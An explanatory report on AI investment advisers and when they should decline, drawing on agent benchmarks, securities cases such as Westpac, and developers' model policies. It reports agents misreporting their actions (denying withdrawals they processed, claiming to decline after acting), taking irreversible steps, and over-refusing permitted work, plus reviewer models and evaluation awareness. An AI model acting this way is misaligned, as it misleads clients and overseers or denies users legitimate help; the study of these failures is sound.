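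An agent that always acts gets the permitted task in each pair right and the other wrong, so it passes no pairs. An agent that always refuses also passes none. An agent that acts with 80 percent probability on each task would pass 0.8 × 0.2, or 16 percent, of pairs on average, and no random policy can average more than 25 percent. To do better, an agent has to base its decision on what changed between the two tasks.

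None of the 17 models passed 60 percent of the pairs in the main comparison. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 59.5 percent and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 59.4 percent. This is a tie, because each model ran each task only once and the margin of error was about 5.5 points. GPT-5.5 passed 52.5 percent, and the much older GPT-4o passed 33.0 percent.

On average, the models succeeded on 80.6 percent of the tasks they should have done but declined only 59.1 percent of those they should have declined. Of the two leaders, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 90.5 percent of the permitted tasks and declined 65.4 percent of the others, while Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded on 76.5 percent and declined 79.0 percent. Opus was the only model better at declining than at acting. A firm worried about unsuitable sales would prefer Opus, though its customers might complain more about refusals.

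Models that were good at completing tasks were not necessarily good at declining them. On 16 pairs of tasks, nearly every model completed the permitted task, and at most one model declined the task it should have declined. Agents were also no more careful when a mistake would do damage. They correctly declined 58.5 percent of the tasks that would have changed something, such as deleting files, and 61.8 percent of those that asked only for information. In one task, the user asked for a $5 million transfer from a personal account. Three models tried to send it and failed only because the account did not hold enough money.

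The kind of problem mattered more. The models passed 67 percent of pairs in which the agent lacked a tool it needed, but only 28 percent of pairs in which pieces of evidence conflicted. The lower score is a bad sign for advice, because clients often contradict themselves. In some tasks, the problem emerged only while the agent was working. In 74 percent of the failures on these tasks, the agent had already seen the evidence of the problem and carried on. The brokers at Western allegedly did much the same with the evidence in their customers' forms.

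### Telling agents to be careful

*Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* reported in 2025 that explicitly telling agents to quit when in doubt raised their safety scores by an average of 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 3, across 12 models.

Liu and colleagues tested both halves of their pairs with an instruction to check that each request was clear, consistent and achievable, and to refuse or ask if it was not:

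| Model | Did permitted tasks | Declined the others | Passed both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92% → 85% | 44% → 75% | 40% → 63% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 87% → 88% | 43% → 67% | 37% → 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76% → 56% | 79% → 93% | 59% → 51% |

The instruction greatly improved two models that had been too willing to act. It made Opus worse overall, because Opus was already cautious and began refusing two in five of the tasks it should have done. A developer who switches models but keeps the old instructions could therefore make a good adviser refuse too often. The gains may also be somewhat overstated, since the researchers wrote the instruction knowing the kinds of problems in the test.

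The closest result for a newer model comes from a different test, *HERA* (Luo, Wen and colleagues, October 2026). It has 60 pairs in which the user makes the same request twice, but a change to the system makes the request impossible the second time. GPT-6 Astra passed 70.0 percent of the pairs. The tasks differ from AgentAbstain's, so the 10-point difference between this score and Gemini 3.1 Pro's does not measure progress.

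Luo and colleagues also show that a model can decline more of the tasks it should without becoming less useful. They repeatedly revised the software around GPT-5.6 Luna, including its prompts, memory and tools, and made new tasks aimed at the model's remaining mistakes. On the 60 test pairs, the share of impossible tasks it declined rose from 61.7 to 83.3 percent, and the share of possible tasks it completed rose from 68.3 to 76.7 percent. The same software made 19 other models better at declining, by 15.3 points on average.

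### Agents that say they declined

An agent that should decline has two things to get right: it must not take the action, and it must tell the user that it has not done so. Liu and colleagues checked the first in a log of the agent's tool calls and used a language model to judge the second from its final message. That gives four outcomes for the tasks agents should have declined:

| Took the action or delivered the result? | Told the user it was declining? | Share of runs |
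|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | 59.9% |
| No | No | 17.8% |
| Yes | No | 19.7% |
| Yes | Yes | 2.6% |

Only the top row counts as a success. In the second row, the agent does no harm, but the user may not realise that nothing has happened. For example, a client could wait weeks for a transfer that her adviser had dropped without telling her.

The outcome in the bottom row is the most worrying, though it is rare. When a user asked for one flight to be cancelled and another booked, seven models cancelled the flight and only then pointed out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other, leaving the traveller with no flight. An investment agent could make the same mistake by selling a client's fund before checking whether the replacement suits her. On tasks that would have changed something, GPT-5.1 acted and then claimed to have declined in 10.1 percent of the runs where it should have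 declined, and GPT-5.2 did so in 8.6 percent.

A related test in *Agentic Abstention* (Luo, Wen and Wang, 2026) distinguishes agents that stop as soon as they can tell a task is impossible from agents that stop only after further pointless steps. Stopping late mostly wastes time in an online shopping task, but an agent with access to a brokerage account could make a trade in one of those extra steps.

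### A simulated bank

In *The Harness Is the Model* (November 2026), Huyut tested agents on the kind of rules bank staff must follow. He built a simulated retail bank with a 40-section operations manual, based largely on EU law, and wrote 156 cases for it. In many of them, the customer asked for something the manual forbade, then pressed the agent to make an exception in a scripted second message. Four open-weight models, which a bank could run on its own computers, each handled every case in five software set-ups, for a total of 3,120 episodes.

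Huyut counted two kinds of error separately. A violation was a forbidden action or message, such as refunding a payment after the time limit. An over-refusal was a failure to do something the manual required, such as issuing a refund the customer was owed.

| Software set-up | Episodes with neither error |
|---|---|
| The bank's software runs the checks first, and the model then decides | 90.5% |
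| The model calls tools step by step, with the full manual | 88.8% |
| As above, but the model must search the manual | 87.3% |
| As above with the full manual, plus a long customer history | 88.5% |
| As above with the full manual, plus a reviewer | 92.1% |

The reviewer was a second copy of the same model, which read the manual and the conversation and could block any action or message. Adding it to the same set-up cut violations from 9.6 to 6.4 percent of 624 episodes, or from about 60 to 40. Over-refusals stayed about the same, at 1.6 percent without the reviewer and 1.4 percent with it, although Huyut had predicted that it would also block things it should have allowed. The main drawback was that the models had to read about 1.8 times as much text.

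The agents got about two thirds of the cases right, with or without the reviewer, when a rule let customers withdraw from a loan within 14 days. The reviewer probably didn't help because both copies of the model miscounted the days in the same way. An AI adviser that has to compare a bond's maturity date with the date of a roof repair should use ordinary software to calculate the number of days between them.

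Some differences are larger than the averages across the four models suggest. Of the four, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Flash Next scored highest with a reviewer, at 93.6 percent, and lowest when it had to search the manual, at 82.1 percent. The evidence that set-ups affect models differently fell just short of statistical significance. Still, a bank could be making a mistake if it chose a model based on its score in one set-up and then used it in another.

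### What the conversation leaves out

In 26.1 percent of the agents' 287 violations, the agent denied to the customer what it had just done. Typically, a customer asked to withdraw from a loan after the 14-day period had ended, and the agent processed the withdrawal. When the customer then asked for an exception, the agent replied that the period had expired and it could not help, so someone who read only the conversation would have recorded a correct refusal.

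These false denials can occur without any attempt to deceive. They were most common in the set-up where the model wrote a list of actions and then a message to the customer in a single reply. In several cases the model corrected its own miscount of the days partway through the message, but the withdrawal was already on the list, and the software carried it out.

The 26 percent figure is approximate. Huyut treats this part of the study as exploratory. Two language models compared the agents' messages with their actions, and his own blind check of 100 episodes largely matched their results. The scripted second message may also have raised the number, because it was worded as if the agent had refused, which encouraged the agent to agree. False denials occurred in about 2.4 percent of all episodes, so most conversations were accurate about what the agent had done, but an auditor who relied on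 the agents' accounts to find violations would miss about a quarter of them.

In Liu and colleagues' test, about 12 percent of the runs in which an agent wrongly went ahead ended with a message claiming that it had declined. The two studies used different tasks and models, but in both, the agents' own accounts of what they had done were unreliable. Some of Chase's trade confirmations were also unreliable, because they called his own recommendations "unsolicited". For an AI agent, at least, the action log can easily show what it did.

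### From wrong answers to unsuitable products

Competent people may disagree about whether any of a set of products suits a client, because that is a judgement, whereas anyone can check the answer to a mathematics question. The digital advisers in the Cerulli comparison disagreed widely about a single young saver.

Models are probably worse at rejecting a whole list of options when the question calls for judgement. Tam and colleagues gave 28 models questions from many subjects, with the right answer replaced by "none of the above". Accuracy fell by 18 percent in college mathematics and by either 48 or 66 percent in business ethics, for which the study gives two conflicting figures. Tam and colleagues suggest that a model can solve a mathematics problem first and then check whether its answer is listed, but in business ethics it has to compare the options with one another and can easily pick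 the best of them even when none is right. An adviser choosing among investments has to compare options in much the same way.

Kim and Jung saw a similar difference when they gave two models 340 questions from several subjects. GPT-5 mini wrongly chose an option in 46.5 percent of cases, compared with 14.4 percent in mathematics. But the 340 questions had three options left after the deletion, while the mathematics questions had nine. Because of this and other differences between the two sets, the subject may not explain the whole gap.

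Some unsuitable products are easier to recognise than these results imply. A seven-year bond is unsuitable for money a client needs in nine months, and a model can establish that by comparing two dates. The mathematics tests are a better guide to cases like this than to cases where a client has moderate savings, mixed feelings about risk and a choice of three mediocre funds.

Some direct evidence about missing information comes from science rather than finance. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (October 2026) gave Claude agents questions to answer from data, with "the data are insufficient" as one of the choices. The agents chose that answer in 57 percent of runs where the researchers had withdrawn the data, and in none where the data were intact. An adviser who behaved like this would often advise clients whose profiles were missing, though it would never turn away a client with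 a complete profile.

One rule in Huyut's bank, taken from European investment law, forbade the agent to sell a complex product to an ordinary customer who had not passed an appropriateness check. The agents handled these cases correctly 94 percent of the time in one set-up and every time in the other four. But in the simulation they were given the result of the check, so the finding shows that a model will usually obey a verdict someone else has reached. That is useful for a firm that leaves the judgement to ordinary software or a human.

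Neither these experiments nor the Chinese fund test SHIJIANBENCH directly measures whether a model can judge for itself that nothing on a list suits a client.

Researchers could adapt the existing methods to investment advice. *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?* (October 2026) already applies the deleted-answer design to clinical judgement, and scores models separately on the questions they had first answered correctly. For investments, a tester could begin with the woman who has to pay the roofer and add a fourth product to the adviser's list, an insured eight-month deposit that pays more than her savings account. If a model reliably recommends the deposit, it can identify a product that suits her. The tester then removes the deposit and asks again. If the model now recommends the annuity, it has failed to abstain despite being able to tell which products suit her.

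Because the two versions form a pair, a model that always declined would also fail. Several experienced advisers would have to agree on the right answer to both versions before the test began. Cases on which they disagreed would be dropped, just as Kim and Jung had to throw out the question about the toucans. This would make the scores more trustworthy, but the test would contain only the easier judgements.

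## What a written rule and its audit need

A developer who wants an AI adviser to pass that test has to write down when it should decline. The cases and rules from America, the EU and Britain agree on much of what to write:

| Case or rule | Reason to decline | Who must prove what | Does the client's consent help? | Record left behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanly, Kaufman, Siegel | Too little known about the product | Seller needs an adequate basis; regulator must show he had none | No | Sales papers and testimony |
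| Western, Chase | Product did not fit the client's profile | Broker needs a reasonable basis; SEC must show he had none | No | Customer forms, some of them altered |
| Article 54 | Client information missing, or nothing suitable | Firm must explain how its advice suits the client | Not for advice, but she may order the product herself | A report on any advice, but apparently none on declining to advise |
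| British Steel | No proof that leaving beat staying | Adviser must prove the case for leaving; FCA must prove he was wrong | Not for advice, but she may insist | Advice files, a third of them too thin to judge |
| Robinhood | Too little known about the customer | Firm must check before it approves an account | No, although she chooses the trades | Applications, but at one broker no record of refusals |

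In every row, the adviser or firm needed grounds before acting, and the customer's eagerness did not count as grounds. The rows differ on where the adviser starts. An American broker compares the alternatives without favouring any of them, while a British pension adviser assumes that the client should stay until he can show otherwise. Whoever writes a rule must choose a starting point, and a stronger presumption against change will block more good recommendations.

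The records are weakest where an adviser declined to make a recommendation or should have declined. A sale leaves an order and a payment, but a refusal may leave nothing, so the rule has to require a record of the refusal.

### A procedure for declining

Let s stand for the status quo and x for any product in the option set. The adviser may recommend x only if four conditions hold:

1. **C(x).** The adviser has every fact about the client that could change whether x fits, and those facts are current and consistent.
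2. **P(x).** The adviser has the required facts about x from a current source and has used them to work out what x would cost and pay.
3. **L(x) ≥ N.** L(x) is the money the client would have in a bad case on the date she needs it, and N is the amount she needs.
4. **V(x) > V(s) + m(x).** V measures how well an option serves the client. The margin m(x) is larger for steps that she cannot reverse, such as giving up a guaranteed pension.

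A product passes if it meets all four conditions. It fails as soon as the known facts show that it cannot meet the third or fourth, even if other facts are missing. Otherwise it stays open. The adviser then does one of three things:

- If at least one product passes, it recommends the one with the highest V(x).
- If none passes but at least one is open, it recommends nothing yet. It tells the client which fact is missing, and asks her for it or looks it up.
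- If every product fails, it tells the client that nothing on offer suits her, and why.

An open product might turn out to be better than one that passes. If one more question could settle the matter, the adviser should ask it before recommending anything, because the best-interest standard requires the adviser to compare a recommendation with reasonable alternatives.

The client's appetite for risk belongs in V. A cautious client may put a low value on a volatile fund that she could afford to hold. But appetite does not change N, so Chase could not have satisfied the third condition by citing Horvath's wish to speculate. The procedure does not cover orders that clients place on their own initiative, but an agent that chooses trades for a client should follow the same steps before each trade.

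### The roof repair in numbers

The 68-year-old woman has $30,000 and needs all of it in nine months. In this example, her savings account pays 2 percent a year, or $450 over the nine months. The annuity has a 7 percent surrender charge, and the money inside it earns just enough to cover its fees. The leveraged fund doubles the market's gains and losses, and nobody will buy the bond from her early. The example leaves out the fund's fees and daily reset, as well as the bond's interest. The adviser thinks the market has a 30 percent chance of falling by 20 percent, a 30 percent chance of staying level and a 40 percent chance of rising by 20 percent.

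| Cash after nine months | Market falls | Market level | Market rises | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annuity | $27,900 | $27,900 | $27,900 | $27,900 |
| Leveraged fund | $18,000 | $30,000 | $42,000 | $31,200 |
| Seven-year bond | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Savings account (status quo) | $30,450 | $30,450 | $30,450 | $30,450 |

Because the woman has a bill to pay, let V be the cash she would have in the worst case. The annuity then ranks first among the products, but it leaves her $2,100 short of the roofer's bill, and it loses to the savings account:

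V(annuity) − V(savings) = $27,900 − $30,450 = −$2,550

The fund and the bond are even less suitable. The adviser should tell her that none of the firm's products suits money she needs in nine months.

The third condition matters because the fund beats the savings account by $750 on average. An adviser who compared only averages would recommend the fund, leaving the client with a 30 percent chance of being $12,000 short.

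If she had never mentioned the roof, the adviser would not know N or the date. All three products would then be undecided, and the adviser could settle them with one question about when she needs the money.

The procedure can also produce a recommendation. Suppose the firm adds an insured eight-month deposit that pays 3 percent a year. It would earn her $600, and after a ninth month back in savings she would have about $30,650. That is $200 more than she would have by keeping the money in savings throughout, with no more risk, so the deposit passes unless the margin is higher than $200.

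The case is harder if the roof costs $32,000, because her savings would fall $1,550 short and only the leveraged fund could close the gap. The fund would do so only if the market rose, leaving a 60 percent chance that she would still be short, including a 30 percent chance that she would lose $12,000. Under the procedure, the adviser rejects the fund. The adviser can help more by telling her about the shortfall now, while she has nine months to find the money or agree on instalments with the roofer.

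### Why a confidence threshold is not enough

A developer might prefer something simpler and let the adviser answer only when it is confident enough. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs c points and abstaining scores 0. If the answer has a probability p of being right, answering scores on average:

p − c(1 − p) = p(1 + c) − c

Answering is better than abstaining if this is above zero, which means:

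p > c ÷ (1 + c)

Engineers call this Chow's rule, after C. K. Chow, who studied machines that read printed characters. If a mistake does as much harm as a right answer does good, the threshold is 50 percent. If it does four times as much harm, the threshold is 80 percent, as in the pension example. At 19 times, it is 95 percent.

The rule works only if p is accurate. With c = 4, a model that reports 90 percent confidence but is right 70 percent of the time would clear the threshold and lose half a point per answer on average.

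The rule also leaves out the option of asking for missing information, which can score far better than either answering or abstaining. Suppose c = 4 and p = 0.7, so that answering loses half a point on average and abstaining scores nothing. If the adviser could ask a question, at a 0.05-point penalty, that would reveal whether its answer is right, it could answer in the 70 percent of cases where it is right and abstain in the rest, for an average score of 0.65.

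The most serious problem for an adviser is what p measures. Suppose a model has the woman's full profile and thinks that the annuity has a 2 percent chance of suiting her and that the fund and the bond have a 0.1 percent chance each. The software accepts only A, B or C, so it rescales these three figures to add up to 100 percent. The annuity's share becomes:

2 ÷ (2 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 91 percent

That clears the 80 percent threshold, so the adviser recommends the annuity, although it puts the probability that nothing fits at about 98 percent. Raising the threshold does not solve the problem, because further facts may increase the model's probability that the annuity is the best of the three.

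The model therefore has to estimate whether each product is suitable, which is a different question from which one is best. The scoring has to change too. Under Chow's rule every abstention scores 0, so a model that correctly tells the woman "nothing here suits you" scores the same as one that gives up. That statement can be right or wrong, so it should earn 1 point when it is true and lose points when the eight-month deposit was on the list. An adviser that says it cannot tell yet should score 0.

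### What developers write now

The companies that make the models have written rules of their own. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) compares guiding a model by clear rules with cultivating its judgement. Clear rules make violations easier to identify and the model harder to manipulate. But they cannot anticipate every situation, and a model that follows them rigidly may do harm.

An adviser's duty to abstain needs both rules and judgement. A rule can cover whether the adviser knows when the client needs her money, because that is a matter of fact, and ordinary software can enforce the rule however hard the client pushes. Deciding whether a mediocre fund suits her may take judgement. A rule strict enough to stop every doubtful sale of that kind would also stop many good ones.

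Anthropic regards too much caution as a real risk, alongside the risk of doing harm. This is reasonable, since most people who ask for help should get it. But a firm that builds an adviser on Claude should probably state explicitly that when no product passes, declining to recommend one is the helpful answer, rather than leaving the model to weigh the two risks in each conversation.

OpenAI regulates licensed advice partly through its customer terms. Its *Usage policies* (2026), whose current version took effect on November 20, forbid customers to build or offer AI tools that give others tailored advice requiring a licence "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". Customers also may not imply that the AI holds a licence, or automate high-stakes financial actions without human review. OpenAI can grant exceptions to some of its restrictions.

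An earlier version barred the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license", according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice*. The new wording makes it clearer that the ban applies to people who offer such tools to others. The woman with the roof repair would not violate it by asking ChatGPT about her own money.

These terms limit who may offer advice but give the adviser no method for deciding what to recommend. Involving a professional does not guarantee suitable advice, since Siegel and Reynolds were both professionals. The policy also does not define "human review." If the woman sets a $30,000 cap and lets an agent trade within it, a person has reviewed the limit but not the trades. Bloomberg Government describes the terms as a way for AI companies to shift liability to users, which would not make the advice suitable.

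OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) sets out how the company's models should behave and gives each instruction a level of authority. Nobody outside the company can override root-level rules. Developers who build on the model can override developer-level defaults, but users cannot. Both developers and users can override user-level defaults.

A February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec included the rule "Provide information without giving regulated advice" at developer level, as Mowshowitz notes in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. A licensed firm could therefore switch the rule off for its own adviser, and would have to if the adviser is to give regulated advice. The firm would then need to write a replacement, because a model without the rule is allowed to give such advice but has no instruction about when to withhold it.

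The 2025 version also made inaction the default for models when two root-level principles conflict. This rule is sensible for emergencies, but a model following it would not have sold Marta's shares when she needed the cash.

OpenAI published the current version of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations that their instructions do not address. One of the new version's five core values is care, and Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that care includes following relevant professional norms. A financial adviser's duty to abstain is plausibly one of those norms. But a tester could not work out from that phrase which facts a model must have before it recommends a bond.

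Another passage in the new version, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), is more directly relevant to abstention. It concerns users who may later regret a request. The model can raise consequences they have overlooked and help them reflect, but it should not treat its prediction of what they will decide as a decision they have already made. Mowshowitz takes this to mean that the model should warn people who are making a mistake and then let them make it.

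Securities law also allows an adviser to carry out a client's own order, but a warning does not excuse an unsuitable recommendation. An agent that follows both could buy the annuity on the woman's explicit order after a warning, but it could not suggest it.

For the same reason, a firm should put its duty to abstain at a level that users cannot override. If the duty were only a user-level default, a client could waive it by telling the agent to stop being so careful, and Regulation Best Interest does not allow that waiver.

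### Blocking the action outside the model

Even a clear instruction may not be enough, because a model can misapply it. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, propose that ordinary software check each action just before the agent takes it. The two Brown University researchers argue that training, tests and product metrics all reward agents for going ahead. Many tests, for example, give no credit for stopping to ask. Their software looks for three kinds of gap:

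| Gap | Example | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Specification: the action lacks a required detail | "Give Sarah a $500 bonus", when two employees are called Sarah | Ask for that detail |
| Verification: the agent cannot confirm the current state | A server may not have restarted | Make one limited check, then continue or hand over to a person |
| Authority: the user has not approved this exact step | Paying a $5,000 bonus | State what will happen and ask for approval |

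The firm decides in advance which details each tool requires and which actions need approval, so the agent's reasoning cannot remove a check. For approval, a second model checks the conversation for the user's agreement to the specific action. It does not receive the agent's reasoning, so a single misleading input is less likely to cause both models to make a mistake.

The researchers tested seven models on 144 scenarios involving personnel records and computer servers. In 120 of them the agent should have stopped. The other 24 supplied what was missing, so the agent should have gone ahead. Each model ran with no policy on abstaining, with a written instruction to be careful, and with the software check. In each cell, the first figure is the share of unsafe actions stopped and the second is the share of permitted actions completed:

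| Model | No policy | Instruction only | Software check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% / 79% | 83% / 4% | 90% / 92% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 68% / 71% | 78% / 79% | 90% / 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% / 29% | 76% / 8% | 90% / 79% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% / 92% | 63% / 83% | 88% / 75% |

Given the instruction, GPT-4o completed only one of the 24 permitted tasks. Models often kept asking users to confirm what they had already confirmed. With the software check, all seven models stopped between 87.5 and 91 percent of the unsafe actions and completed between 75 and 92 percent of the permitted ones. Llama became safer but completed fewer permitted tasks than it did with no policy.

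The software may account for less of the recovery in completed tasks than the table suggests. The prompt in that condition also included a sentence telling agents not to ask again once a user had confirmed an action. The instruction-only prompt lacked this sentence, which might have fixed much of the problem by itself. The "no policy" prompt was not neutral, because it instructed agents to proceed efficiently and not delay. The scenarios were paraphrases of 24 original cases, so the 24 permitted tasks probably represent only about four different situations.

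Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian attribute the remaining tenth or so of unsafe cases to agents that refused in conversation without calling a tool, so the software had nothing to block and recorded nothing. If that is right, some of these agents behaved safely but left no record.

The researchers did not test financial tasks, and they expect finance to need its own rules about who can authorise what. Their three gaps also don't cover the adviser's third ground for abstention. Suppose the woman's agent is about to put $30,000 into the annuity. The order names the product, the amount and the account, so there is no specification gap. The agent has confirmed the price and her balance, so there is no verification gap. She has typed "yes, go ahead", so there is no authority gap either, and the software would let the purchase through.

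An investment agent therefore needs a fourth check, for whether the product fits the client. Software can do part of it, such as comparing the date the client needs her money with the date the product pays out. It can also apply a rule that her "yes" doesn't count as her own order if the agent suggested the purchase. A model or a person will need to do the parts that take judgement, and the firm can require one of them to approve the result before the order goes through.

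### What to record when the adviser declines

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian would have the software record the time, the tool it blocked, the condition that was not met, the user's message, the next step and how that step turned out. For an investment adviser, the record should also show which products it considered and why each one failed or stayed open. The woman's record might look like this:

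| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Client's words | "I need all of it for the roofer in nine months" |
| Status quo | $30,000 in savings at 2 percent |
| Annuity | Failed: pays $27,900 after surrender charge |
| Leveraged fund | Failed: $18,000 if the market falls 20 percent |
| Bond | Failed: matures in seven years |
| Ground | Nothing on the list fits |
| Told the client | Keep the money in savings; an insured deposit elsewhere may pay more |
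| What happened next | No order within 30 days |

The firm's software should create a record at the end of every advice conversation, even when the agent never tried to trade. That would capture refusals that a check on tool calls misses.

The recorded ground needs checking too. The researchers report how often an agent that stopped gave a reason, and their software is designed to make that figure 100 percent. But an agent can meet this measure by naming the wrong condition. If an adviser tells the woman that it needs more information when nothing on the list can suit her, she may needlessly spend an evening looking for her tax return.

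The firm can also use the records to find gaps in its product list, for example if the adviser turns away 300 clients in a month because the list has no safe short-term deposit.

### Testing before launch

The audit should begin before the adviser has any clients, with paired cases like those in Liu and colleagues' test. The pairs should cover all three grounds:

| Ground | Version with a right recommendation | Change that makes declining right |
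|---|---|---|
| Too little known about the client | She gives the date she needs the money | She leaves the date out |
| Too little known about the product | The current prospectus is available | Only last year's brochure is available |
| Nothing fits | The list includes an eight-month deposit | The deposit is gone |

To pass a pair, the adviser should also have to name the correct ground when it declines. The firm should count the two kinds of failure separately, because an adviser that recommends too readily needs stricter checks and one that declines too readily needs looser ones.

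An audit needs a way to grade the adviser's answers. OpenAI tests its models against the Model Spec with a prompt for each principle and a short rubric that defines compliance for a grading model. At least one researcher reviews each prompt. OpenAI found that rubrics make the grading more accurate, though in theory the grader could work from the Spec alone. For the roof case, a rubric could fail any answer that recommends any of the three products or omits the nine-month deadline. The grader should see the action log as well as the messages.

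At this stage the firm should also run the repeat test, in which the same client gives slightly different answers on two occasions. It should pair this with a test of clients whose needs really differ, because an adviser that gives everyone the same portfolio would pass the repeat test.

A model may behave better in a test than with real clients if it can tell the two apart. Under the current Model Spec, according to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's models should treat the side effects of their actions as real even when a task looks like an evaluation. A model may not always follow this rule, so a firm has to check real conversations as well as test results.

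### Checking real conversations

After launch, different checks find different faults:

| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A record for every abstention | Refusals with no reason or the wrong ground; gaps in the product list | Unsuitable recommendations, and reasons invented afterwards |
| Action log against messages | Trades that the agent denied making, and transfers it dropped without telling the client | Unsuitable trades that it reported honestly |
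| Paired cases | Advisers that always recommend or always decline | Problems that nobody thought to put in a pair |
| Repeated clients | Advice that swings on an unreliable answer | Advice that is wrong in the same way each time |
| Search for altered profiles | Answers that change just before a purchase | Profiles that were wrong from the start |
| Search for switches to execution-only | Clients whom the agent talked into placing "their own" orders | Clients who take the agent's suggestion to another firm |

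The firm can compare the log with the messages in every conversation. It can also prevent many false denials by having ordinary software write the confirmation from the log, so that the client sees "Bought: annuity, $30,000" whatever the model outputs next.

An auditor can look for altered profiles by checking the date and direction of each change. People's circumstances get better and worse, so changes should go both ways. If 50% of changes normally make riskier products available, but 90% do so in the week before a purchase, somebody or something is probably steering the answers. The auditor should also compare the profile with the client's own words to catch entries such as a pay rise the client never mentioned.

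To check switches to execution-only service, an auditor can usefully search for orders in products that the adviser had recently rejected, discussed or left open. The auditor can then read the conversation before each order to see whose idea it was.

Searches like these find suspicious cases, but they cannot measure how often the adviser is wrong. To measure that, the firm needs a random sample of cases, reviewed by people who know what the adviser knew at the time but not how the investment turned out. The 16 files in Dunne's case left a very wide range of possible error rates, but a random sample of about 400 would usually give an estimate within 5 percentage points of the true rate.

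The auditor should sample recommendations and refusals separately. If an adviser holds 10,000 conversations a month and declines to recommend anything in 1,000 of them, a random sample of 400 would contain only about 40 refusals, too few for a good estimate of over-refusal. Even a large sample can miss rare disasters. If reviewers find no unsuitable advice in 300 conversations, the true rate could still be as high as 1 percent, or 100 clients a month.

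Reviewers should also flag advice that was right only by luck. If an adviser guesses a client's deadline correctly, the firm should still fix whatever caused the adviser to guess, because a later guess could be wrong.

A leading question could get past all of these checks. Suppose the adviser asks each new client, "You won't need this money for a few years, will you?" Many will agree without thinking. The profile then contains the client's own words and never changes, the log matches the messages, and the recommendation suits the profile. The test cases might not reveal the problem if the simulated clients always state their deadlines clearly. Client surveys might not reveal it either, just as they didn't at British Steel. To find the problem, the firm would have to telephone perhaps 100 clients, ask neutrally when they will need the money, and compare their answers with their profiles.

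## Where the comparison with securities advice fails

Regulators wrote their rules on advice for people who sell investments, and an AI adviser differs from those people in several ways. A broker's duties, for example, begin when he makes a recommendation, but a chatbot can discuss a user's savings for an hour while its maker maintains that it gives only information. An Australian bank used a similar defence for its telephone staff and lost.

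### Westpac's courtesy calls

Australians save for retirement in superannuation accounts, and a worker who has changed jobs may have several. Between 2013 and 2016, two companies in the Westpac banking group that ran superannuation funds encouraged members to "roll over" their savings from other providers into a Westpac account. The campaign added almost A$650 million to the funds they managed, according to the High Court of Australia in *Westpac Securities Administration Ltd v Australian Securities and Investments Commission* (2021).

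Westpac first wrote to members, offering to search for their other accounts. It said that combining accounts could save on fees, and recommended that anyone with a financial adviser ask for personal advice. Someone from its "Super Activation Team" then phoned them. The case concerned 14 members, and the court looked most closely at two calls to one of them, whom it called member 1.

The caller described the call as a quick courtesy call and warned that "everything discussed today is general in nature" and would not take account of personal financial needs. The caller then asked what member 1 saw as the main benefits of having all the money in one place. After member 1 answered, the caller said that easier management and lower fees were the "two main reasons our clients do like to bring their supers together". The judges called this technique social proofing, because it reassures a customer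 that other people share her reasons. The caller then offered to move the money over the phone, which required only a tax file number.

The calls left out facts that might have counted against the move. Member 1's caller did not know how much was in the other accounts. Westpac also did not know what fees those accounts charged, and the callers did not mention exit penalties or the insurance that a member could lose. Suppose an old account costs A$150 a year and includes A$200,000 of life insurance. Closing it saves the fee, but a member who has since become ill may be unable to replace the insurance. The callers' question about benefits could not reveal this risk, because members could answer it only with reasons to move.

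Neither company had a licence to give personal advice. Under Australian law, advice is personal if the adviser has considered at least one of the client's objectives, financial situation and needs, or if a reasonable person might expect the adviser to have done so. All other advice is general, and the adviser need only warn the client that it doesn't take her circumstances into account. An adviser who gives personal advice must provide a written statement and act in the client's best interests.

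The first judge thought Westpac's advice was general. An appeal court disagreed, and in February 2021 all five High Court judges upheld the appeal court's decision. They rejected each argument for treating the advice as general:

| Argument | The High Court's answer |
|---|---|
| The call began with a disclaimer | The caller then asked for the member's goals and used them to support the transfer |
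| The advice was free | Members already paid Westpac fees, and it stood to gain from the transfer |
| The caller knew too little to have considered the member's situation | Advice can be personal if it takes account of a single objective |
| Everybody wants lower fees | A common goal can still be the member's own |

The third answer matters most for abstention. Both sides agreed that the callers had not considered the members' circumstances. If that had made the advice general, an adviser could have escaped the stricter duties by asking fewer questions. The court looked instead at what a member might reasonably expect, and found that the calls suggested nothing else needed considering.

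ASIC (2021), the Australian regulator that brought the case, listed the best-interests duty among those Westpac had breached. Parliament created that duty in 2012, along with a list of steps an adviser could take to show he had met it. One step was to make reasonable inquiries if the client's information was incomplete. Another was for the adviser to assess whether he had the expertise to give the advice, and to decline if he did not. A later government review recommended dropping the list, so anyone relying on it would need to check the current law.

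The step on expertise is still useful to copy. An adviser may have all the facts about a client and a product and still be unable to work out the tax on a transfer. A developer can test an AI adviser on each subject and use ordinary software to block it from advising on those where it does badly.

### Chatbots that give only information

A chatbot could easily follow the pattern of the Westpac call by telling a user that it does not give financial advice, asking about her goals and then explaining why an annuity would meet them. If it added that many people in her position choose annuities, it would be using social proofing too.

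The ruling does not settle how Australian courts would treat such a chatbot. Westpac already held the members' money as their trustee, telephoned them, and wanted more of their savings. By the final appeal it had conceded that its callers recommended the transfer. A chatbot company usually holds none of the user's money and may gain nothing from her choice of fund. She might therefore expect less from it, or she might expect more if she has just typed in her income, debts and plans.

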